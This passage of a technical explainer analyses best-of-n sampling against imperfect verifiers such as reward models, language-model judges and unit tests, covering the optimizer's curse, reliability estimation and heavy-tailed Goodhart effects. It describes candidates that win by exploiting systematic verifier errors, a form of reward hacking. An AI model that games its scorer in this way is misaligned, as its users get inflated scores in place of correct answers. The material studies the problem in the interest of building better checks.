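# Selection bias when inference-time search optimizes against imperfect verifiers

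## Drawing many answers and keeping the one the verifier rates highest

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. A language model writes text one fragment at a time and picks each fragment partly at random, so it often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In best-of-n, a program collects n answers (the candidates), a second program (the verifier) scores each one, and the user sees only the candidate with the highest score. The method is a form of inference-time search, which means it uses extra computing power while the model answers rather than during training.

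The weak point of this method is the verifier. Nearly every verifier in practical use makes mistakes, and choosing the highest of many scores tends to favour answers that were mistakenly scored too high. The winning score is therefore too high on average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. If the verifier is bad enough, drawing more candidates makes the returned answers worse.

### Why draw more than one answer

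Drawing many answers helps because a model that usually gets a question wrong can still be likely to get it right at least once. If the model answers correctly with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples. With p = 0.3, ten tries include a correct answer 97% of the time, and with p = 0.1, fifty tries do so 99.5% of the time.

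Drawing more answers makes a correct one more likely to be among them, but a selection method may still fail to pick it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the draws, separately from how often a selection method finds that answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, with each project's own tests deciding which attempts worked. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems without such tests, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had coverage of 82.9% at 100 draws and 98.44% at 10,000. Yet when a majority vote or a learned scorer chose the final answer, accuracy went from 40.50% to at most 41.41% over the same range.

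Stronger models have not closed that gap. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work. They found that a perfect selector would solve 98.9% of the tasks, while their own selection system scored 86.5%.

AI developers use the method too, at least for benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. The released product did not offer that mode. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* noted that the launch figures for Claude 4 again included results from several samples and an internal scorer. Each extra sample takes as much compute as the last but improves the result less, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive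 Best-of-N* (2026) treats this tradeoff as basic to the method.

### The main kinds of verifier

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have ranked, adjusting the network until it gives the preferred answer the higher number. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), developers use reward models throughout the later stages of training to estimate human preference, so a team that wants to try best-of-n often already has one. Kwok and colleagues argue that such models depend heavily on their training data and often do poorly outside it.

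A language-model judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade an answer or pick the better of two, and it needs no special training. Its grades are coarse. In Terminal-Bench comparisons by Kwok and colleagues, a standard judge gave both attempts the same score 27% of the time, which leaves the choice between them to chance. They addressed this by averaging all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so that two attempts that both round to 15 out of 20 can still receive different scores.

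Step scorers, also called process reward models, grade each step of a worked solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a common rule of choosing the solution whose lowest step score is highest, since one bad step can ruin a proof or calculation.

Unit tests check candidate code by running it on known inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Where a project has no suitable tests, a model can write them. The system *CodeMonkeys*, for example, samples many edits for each bug, narrows them down by voting with model-written tests, and has a model make the final choice.

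Tests accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, even though they look more objective than judges. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases and so pass faulty code. It also describes a standard grading script for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, that searches for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. The script marks a correct solution wrong if it ends with any other wording.

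### The procedure

Best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the same model for the same question.
2. Give each candidate a verifier score.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

The model's internal weights stay as they were, so anyone who can sample from a model and score its answers can use the method.

Beam search applies the same idea to unfinished answers. It extends each of a few partial solutions in several ways, keeps the few results the verifier scores highest, and repeats until the solutions are complete. The verifier's scores therefore determine many selections per question instead of one, and its errors can affect each one.

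### Four answers to one sum

In this invented example, a model produces four candidate answers to 48 + 37 + 26, which equals 111. The verifier's score is meant to be the probability that a candidate is right. True quality, which is what the user cares about, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Candidate | Answer | True quality | First score | Second score, if the error was noise | Second score, if the error is systematic |
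|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| B | 101 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| C | 111 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| D | 112 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Best-of-4 returns D, which is wrong. Its overstatement (score minus true quality) is 0.81. Across all four candidates, the average score is 0.65 and the average quality is 0.50, so picking one at random would give an average overstatement of only 0.15 and a correct answer half the time.

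Two kinds of verifier error could have put D on top. The last two columns show what happens when the verifier scores everything again. If D's first score was a fluke, its second is lower, and the average of the two puts A in front. Error that changes from one scoring to the next is noise. But if D sets out its working very neatly and the verifier gives higher scores to neat working, D will get about 0.80 every time. This is systematic error. A candidate that wins because of systematic error is an exploit, whether or not anything in the model was directed at the error.

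### How much of the error is noise

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers fifty times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict for that pair, and on one question the figure reached 56%. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on easier comparisons should be more consistent. The order of the two answers also varied between trials, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for one position rather than from chance.

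A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 language models. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 on agreement with themselves across repeated runs but still favoured answers by position. Qwen 3 8B picked the answer in one slot about 69% of the time, where a fair judge would pick it 50% of the time. The best judges in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had almost no position bias, so the problem lies with particular models rather than with language-model judges in general.

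Scores also vary more between judges than between reruns of the same judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that the spread between three judges was two to four times the spread across reruns of a single judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges graded the same Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points. Averaging repeated grades made each judge's scores more stable, but not as accurate as a second trained human's.

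A verifier that is equally harsh or lenient toward every candidate does not affect which one is selected, because adding or subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Wahi (2026) gives a one-line example of this in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Uniform leniency does mislead the user about how good the answer is, but a bias that favors some candidates over others, such as a preference for neat layout, can change which answer is returned.

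Kwok and colleagues tested two remedies by measuring how often a verifier rated a successful attempt above a failed one. Scoring each attempt sixteen times raised the rate from 74.7% to 77.4% by averaging out noise. Asking about three separate criteria and combining the results gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion alone. Both gains were rather small, and most of the verifier's mistakes remained.

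### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes which answers users see, and researchers often want a number for the size of the change. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each answer that selection might return, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, then average over the answers in the proportions in which selection returns them:

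KL = Σ P_after(y) · log [P_after(y) / P_before(y)]

If selection changes nothing, the result is zero. It grows as selection concentrates on answers that the model seldom writes by itself.

For best-of-n there is a simple ceiling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. At n = 16 this comes to about 1.8, and at n = 32 to about 2.5. Doubling the number of candidates therefore buys a modest extra movement of about 0.7.

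Earlier papers treated the formula as the exact KL divergence, but it is only an upper bound, and Beirami and colleagues give an example where it is far too high. In their example, a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely, and one is better than the other. With two draws, selection returns the better answer three times in four, so the KL divergence is about 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. With sixteen draws, selection returns the better answer almost always. The true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 1.8 at sixteen draws and keeps growing as draws are added. The bound is close to the true value when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence for n draws by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 for sixteen draws and a δ of one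 in a million. Long written solutions usually meet that condition, and bare numerical answers do not.

KL divergence measures how far selection has shifted the output, but not whether the shift was an improvement. Its formula doesn't include the verifier, so a good verifier and a terrible one can shift the output equally far. Wahi adds that even a small shift can lead to a flawed answer if such answers were already common.

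### Only the ranking has to be right

With a verifier that puts every pair of candidates in the correct order, best-of-n has no problem at all. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that such a verifier is always optimal for best-of-n. The reasoning is short: the top-scoring candidate is then the best of those drawn, and no other rule can extract more from the same draws. Extra candidates can only help. The scores themselves may be wildly off, because only their order enters into the choice. (In reinforcement learning the sizes of the gaps matter too, and the same paper shows that a perfect ranker can be a slow teacher there.)

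Selection does harm only when the verifier misranks the model's own candidates. Published accuracy figures can be misleading because they may be measured on other models' answers. One reward model that Razin and colleagues trained ordered 76.2% of pairs correctly on a standard collection of answers from other models, but 58.7% on answers from the model it was meant to supervise.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, isolated the effect of verifier error by holding everything else constant. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and verifiers of different quality chose from the same 16,384 answers.

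| How the final answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

The perfect verifier matches the coverage of the 32 draws. A verifier that is right nine times in ten scores 24 points lower. On a question with two correct answers among the 32, it accepts about 1.8 of the correct answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is wrong more often than right. At a 30% error rate, majority voting without the verifier works better. The format check makes no random errors, but it is about as useful as a coin toss for choosing an answer.

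In practice, the user sees the winner and its score but not its true quality. Someone who receives "112" with a score of 0.81 needs to know how much of the 0.81 is inflation, and whether another hundred draws would produce a better answer or only a higher-scoring one. A different selection rule might have selected A, and if so, there should be a way to choose that rule in advance. The user also needs to know what confidence to report with the answer, since 0.81 is plainly too high, and how to check the winner with evidence that wasn't used to choose it.

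## Estimating how much the winning score overstates quality

A winning score tends to be too high even when the verifier's errors average zero across all candidates. The excess depends on the number of candidates, how widely their scores vary, and how much of that variation reflects real differences in quality.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the manager should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average zero over many repetitions).

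Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options, each worth zero. The estimate of each option's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 with thirty.

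The general proof takes one line. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

winner's estimate − winner's value ≥ winner's estimate − best's value ≥ best's estimate − best's value.

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The last difference is the best option's estimation error, which averages zero because which option is best depends only on the true values. The winner's overstatement is never smaller than that error, so its average is at least zero, and is above zero if errors sometimes push another option ahead of the best one. This argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, equally large or bell-shaped, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the overstatement.

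Real differences between the options make the overstatement smaller. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with estimation errors of standard deviation 1. The disappointment figures they published for this example came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in a published correction, but the old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

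| Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment, as first published | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The corrected figures fall much more slowly. At Δ = 1, the manager picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time but still overestimates its value by about half a standard deviation.

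The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that picking the option that looks best may still be the right decision, even if the estimate of its value is too optimistic. The manager's three options were all worth zero, so no other choice would have been better, despite the disappointment. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes how much the selected option's value is overstated from how much is lost by not selecting the best option.

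### Auctions and exam retakes

The optimizer's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore leases they won at auction. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company makes its own estimate of how much is there. The highest bid tends to come from the company with the most optimistic estimate, which then overpays unless it has lowered its bid to allow for this. Best-of-n has one verifier estimating many values rather than many bidders estimating one, but the arithmetic of taking the highest estimate is similar, and *The Optimizer's Curse* cites the engineers' paper.

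Regression to the mean is the more general effect. If a class takes two versions of the same exam, the students with the highest marks on the first usually do somewhat worse on the second, because they keep the part of their lead that came from skill but lose most of the part that came from luck. The share of the lead they lose ranges from none, if marks depend only on skill, to all of it, if marks depend only on luck. A best-of-n winner is like the top student on the first exam, so estimating how much its score overstates its quality means estimating what fraction of its lead is skill.

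Animal and plant breeders have long used a formula for that fraction. If a breeder keeps only the tallest plants, the next generation's height advantage over the average equals the parents' advantage times the heritability of height. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that the same equation describes selection among noisily scored candidates, with reliability in place of heritability.

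### A model with normal errors

To turn this into numbers, assume that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Assume too that quality and error both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions across the candidates for a question, and that errors average zero and are as large for good answers as for bad ones. Measure everything from the average candidate, which then has a score of 0 and a quality of 0. The model needs three quantities:

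- s is the standard deviation of the scores.
- h is the reliability, which is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores.
- k(n) is the average value of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

The scores are n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so the highest one averages s·k(n). Next comes the winner's quality. Among all candidates with a given score x, true quality averages h·x. If quality and error vary equally, for instance, h is 0.5, and a high score is on average half quality and half luck. Best-of-n looks only at the scores, so the same relation holds for the candidate it picks. On average, then:

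- the winner's score is s·k(n);
- the winner's true quality is h·s·k(n);
- the overstatement is (1 − h)·s·k(n).

Smith and Winkler's three worthless options are the special case with h = 0, s = 1 and n = 3, which gives 0.85 again. k(n) has no simple formula. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard upper bound √(2 ln n), but it is loose for typical numbers of candidates. At n = 16, the bound is 2.35 and the true value is 1.77.

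Suppose that quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. Then s is √2, or about 1.41, and h is 0.5.

| Candidates | k(n) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Going from 16 candidates to 256 adds 0.75 to both the overstatement and the true quality. In this model, extra candidates raise true quality on average whenever h is above zero, so an inflated score does not by itself show that selection did any harm. At n = 256, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by two standard deviations, but the answer is still much better than a random one.

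At n = 16, a perfect verifier would select candidates with an average quality of 1.77, while the imperfect one selects candidates averaging 1.25. The verifier's errors therefore reduce average quality by 0.52, which is less than half of the overstatement.

### How well the model fits

When candidates do not differ in quality, h is zero, and under the model the overstatement should grow in proportion to k(n). In a simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a system tried several equally good versions of itself on a benchmark and reported the best result. That result was too high by 1.5 percentage points with 3 versions and by 4.0 points with 50. The overstatement grew 2.67 times, close to the 2.66 times by which k(n) increases from 3 versions to 50.

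A second prediction is that a verifier captures a fraction √h of the gain a perfect verifier would obtain. This fraction equals the correlation between scores and true quality among candidates for the same question, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 should capture half of the possible gain, whatever the number of candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the correlation and the share of the gain captured for five judges choosing among four answers to each of about 500 prompts. A random pick captures 0% of the gain, and always picking the answer with the best reference label captures 100%.

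| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every share is within six percentage points of the prediction, which is a good fit for such a crude model, though five judges are a small sample and the reference labels are only proxies for true quality. The top row also shows that a judge can be useful even when its winners' scores are inflated. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.70 means a reliability of 0.49, so about half of its winners' lead would be error if its scores followed the model, yet it still captured more than two-thirds of the gain.

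Hu and Tang tested the normal model on a related kind of selection. They had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time, scored each version on a small set of test questions, and used a few hundred other questions to closely approximate its true quality. When the small set had 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winning version's lead was real, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several sizes of test set, the normal model's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of quality.

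The normal curve does worse because a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Such outliers increase the spread of quality, so the normal model overstates reliability among the better candidates, from which the winner is chosen. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the true rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four ordinary prompts and also found systematic departures from the curve, particularly in the tails. Best-of-n draws its winners from the upper tail, so the formula gives a reasonable first estimate at n = 16 but a riskier one at n = 1,000.

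### Errors that all candidates share

Some errors affect every candidate for a question equally. A judge may misread the question, or give every answer a high score because it treats the topic as easy. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) models such errors by adding a separate offset to the reward scores for each prompt. Like uniform leniency, these errors don't change how the candidates rank.

Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options. An analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount, and a manager picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because it is too low only when both estimates are. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average.

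In the Gaussian model, s and h should include only the part of the error that differs between candidates. In the earlier example, quality and error both have a variance of 1. If half of the error variance is shared, the remaining error variance is 0.5, so the reliability among the candidates is 1/1.5, or 0.67. With 16 candidates, the overstatement falls from 1.25 to 0.72 and the winner's true quality rises from 1.25 to 1.44. Two verifiers with equally large total errors can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are.

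Shared error does affect the score that the user sees. It may average zero over many questions, but it can change the winner's score a lot on any one of them. It also stops averaging out if the system shows only answers whose scores pass a threshold, because a positive shared error helps an answer pass. Hu and Tang calculate the bias from such a threshold when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error, and the developer keeps it only if it appears to be an improvement. When the developer does keep such a change, it looks better than it is by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

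### Errors that are larger for some candidates

The model's optimistic conclusion depends on the verifier's errors having the same spread for every candidate. Suppose that eight of 16 candidates are good answers with a true quality of 1, and the verifier scores them with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The other eight are worthless, with a quality of 0, and the verifier scores them with an error of standard deviation 2. The highest score averages 1 + 0.5 × 1.42, or 1.71, among the good answers and 2 × 1.42, or 2.85, among the worthless ones. Best-of-16 returns a worthless answer about four times in five, compared with half the time for a random pick.

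With one candidate from each group, the good answer would win 69% of the time. The verifier can distinguish the groups, and its errors average zero in both. But a very high score requires a very large error, and nearly all very large errors occur in the noisy group.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that if a verifier's errors are normally distributed but their size depends on true quality, then as the number of candidates grows, the winner's average quality approaches whichever quality level has the largest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. In their simulations where errors were largest on bad answers, quality fell by up to 1.94 standard deviations from its peak by 512 candidates. In one failing case, the verifier's overall ranking accuracy was still 0.828, so a standard accuracy test would not have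 revealed the problem.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the verifier's errors are normally distributed and the same size for every candidate, adding candidates never lowers the average quality of the selected answer, even where quality has a ceiling. Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can also stop the improvement. Because the proof assumes equal error sizes, a single average figure for reliability is not enough. It also helps to check whether the verifier is less consistent on some kinds of answer, such as very long ones, and whether those answers win unusually often. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that discounts noisier estimates more heavily.

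### Estimating reliability

Reliability has to be estimated by comparing candidates for the same question. Estimates that pool different questions are usually higher, because they also reflect how well the judge distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. In Landesberg's main dataset of 5,000 prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The correlation between scores and reference labels was 0.47 over the whole dataset but only 0.27 within a prompt. With the same judge, adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82.

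Scoring the same answer repeatedly measures the judge's noise. Suppose a judge's scores for different answers to one question typically have a variance of 100, and its repeated scores for a single answer have a variance of 40. Noise then accounts for 40% of the variance. The other 60% comes from stable differences between the answers' scores, but part of it may be stable error, such as a preference for neat layout. Repeated scoring alone therefore gives an upper limit on reliability, here 0.60.

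When the verifier is a set of tests, its noise comes from which tests happen to be in the set. Hu and Tang estimated this noise from the results on individual test questions, without running anything twice. Their reliability estimates had almost no bias overall, but an estimate from one run with 16 questions was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

The upper limit can be far above the true value. In Sunkavalli's essay-marking study, nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single marking, and the other three needed two, yet the judges disagreed widely on the marks. Sunkavalli traced 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated markings to the judges' sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature raises a judge's measured reliability without making its marks more correct.

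Kwok and colleagues gained only a little accuracy by scoring each attempt sixteen times, which gives a rough measure of the noise in a more typical verifier. If the differences in score between successful and failed attempts are normally distributed, the rise in accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4% implies that noise made up about a quarter of the variance in those differences, and that more repetition could not have removed the rest.

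Separating stable error from quality takes a labelled sample, meaning a set of candidates whose true quality is known from human experts or some other trusted check. The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect several scored and labelled candidates for each of many questions.
2. For each question, subtract the average score from every score and the average label from every label.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the label differences from the score differences.

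The slope of the line is the fraction of a candidate's lead that is real, which in the Gaussian model equals h. Random mistakes in the labels make the slope less precise but do not bias it, so imperfect labels are still useful if their errors are unrelated to the verifier's. Labels from a second model that also favors neat layout, as the verifier does, would make the slope too high.

Suppose the slope in this example is 0.45. Of the 100 units of variance, 45 are quality, 15 are stable error and 40 are noise. With 16 candidates that average 60 points, the winner's expected score is about 78, but its expected quality is about 68. An estimate based on repeated scoring alone would be 71. Averaging many scorings of each candidate would remove the noise but not the stable error, so it could raise the slope to at most 45/60, or 0.75.

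The slope of label on score is safer than the squared correlation, because a verifier's scale may not match the scale of the labels. In Landesberg's main dataset, the squared correlation within a prompt is only 0.07. But the judge also compressed its scores, so a 1-point difference in the label came with an average difference of only 0.18 in the score. Together these figures imply a slope of about 0.40, which means about 40% of a lead on this judge's scale was real, even though the judge captured only 21% of the possible gain.

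An estimate of reliability also applies only to candidates like those in the sample. If the quality of the candidates in the example had a variance of 10 instead of 45, the same verifier with the same errors would have a reliability of 10/65, or 0.15. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that KR-20, a reliability statistic from educational testing that needs no labels, can mislead for this reason. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against checklists, its marks had a KR-20 of 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct marks. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.7%, changing how much the answers varied moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. A team that switches to a new model or a new type of question should therefore estimate reliability again.

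### How small the winning margin can be

A modern verifier's scores can be close together. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the method of Kwok and colleagues to score 180 attempts at 36 command-line tasks. Each task had five attempts, including both successes and failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and all of them lay between 0.346 and 0.625. The median gap between a task's top two scores was 0.049, and for 14 tasks it was below 0.02. Selecting by these scores picked a successful attempt for 24 tasks.

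Part of the crowding probably comes from the method's arithmetic. Kwok and colleagues compare attempts in pairs and convert each difference in score into a probability that one attempt is better. Their formula gives at most 0.73, when one attempt has the highest possible score and the other has the lowest. The two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so an attempt's average over its comparisons tends to be near 0.5 whether the attempts are all good or all bad. If the published scores are these averages, as seems likely from the set-up, a winning score of 0.55 does not mean the attempt has a 55% chance of being right.

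Scores that are close together can still be useful, because stretching the scale would widen every gap without changing the ranking. A gap's size matters only relative to the noise in the scores. If five attempts are equally good, noise alone will separate the top two scores by an average of about 0.67 times the noise's standard deviation. Sun and colleagues do not report how much the scores change on a second run, but if the standard deviation were 0.03, the average gap between the top two of five equal attempts would be 0.02. A gap of that size would be no evidence that the winner was better than the runner-up.

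Ties are the extreme case, and they made up 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt in Landesberg's main dataset, where the judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which of two answers was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%, though some very easy pairs inflate both shares of the gain. The judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not record. But in a stricter test with four candidates that also counted the resources used by the extra comparisons, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

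## Predicting whether more candidates will raise or lower true quality

Drawing more candidates raised true quality in the normal model but lowered it when the verifier's errors were larger on worthless answers. The direction depends on the verifier's errors at very high scores, because as the number of candidates n grows, the winner tends to come from a smaller fraction at the top of the score distribution. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% by verifier score nearly half the time.

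### What most probably produced an extreme score

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the average true quality of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model each score as true quality plus an error. Raising the number of candidates, n, has an effect similar to raising the threshold, because the winning score climbs.

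They prove two results, both of which assume that the verifier's error on an answer is independent of the answer's quality and that quality has a finite average.

The optimistic result applies to light-tailed errors, for which extreme values are very rare. More precisely, the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, must shrink to zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet this condition. If quality also has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit.

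The pessimistic result applies to heavy-tailed errors under two conditions. First, the errors must be subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very large value, because one of the two nearly always accounts for the whole sum. Second, extreme quality must be much rarer than extreme error. (For some p > 1, t^p times the chance of a quality above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, must shrink to zero as t grows.) When both conditions hold, the average quality of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates.

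For example, suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its quality and the verifier's error, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score is 10, the most likely split is 5 from quality and 5 from error. Average quality with an error of 10 is about 70 billion times less likely. The most likely quality is always half the score, so a score of 20 would point to a quality of 10.

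Now suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. An error of 10 is only about 14 times rarer than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a quality of 0. The candidate is almost certainly an ordinary answer with one huge error, and a higher score makes that explanation even more likely.

Laplace errors, whose tail shrinks by the same factor with every extra unit, lie on the border between normal and heavy-tailed errors. Once a score is high, an extra point is as likely for a bad answer as for a good one, so it gives no new information about quality. Gui and colleagues show what happens as candidates are added when quality has a maximum, as it does when answers are either right or wrong. The selected answer's average quality rises to the maximum with normal errors, levels off somewhere above the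 candidates' average with Laplace errors, and eventually falls back to that average with heavy-tailed errors.

A real search may stop long before it gets near these limits. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, quality peaked and then fell for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although it must eventually return to the average.

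### Tests for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They could not measure errors directly without knowing true quality, so they examined the scores instead, reasoning that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense.

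Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for the text that Starling scored highest. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, and Llama had a probability of about e^−1340 of writing it. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of at most 5.9. The search therefore found none of the enormous scores at low KL divergence that a heavy tail would produce.

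This is decent evidence for light tails in two models that are small by current standards, but it covers only the part of the tail the tests reached. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting a fraction δ of candidates has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 answers would probably not appear in a sample of 16,000.

Best-of-n also has some protection that training lacks. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence, by making a few extreme answers slightly more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

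### Errors that grow with distance from typical answers

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers seem to violate the independence assumption. Without it, light tails guarantee very little. In their counterexample, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on ordinary ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all extreme scores then come from ordinary answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected answers tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, because the best ordinary answers need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. The counterexample still works, since average quality would rise without limit if the errors were independent.

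True quality falls with more candidates only if the verifier's error grows as answers become more unusual. Suppose a verifier scores answers by their thoroughness, x, measured in standard deviations from the average answer. Thoroughness helps up to a point and then becomes padding, so let true quality be x − 0.25(x² − 1), which is highest at x = 2. The verifier's error, 0.25(x² − 1), averages zero over all candidates but grows with the square of the distance from the average answer.

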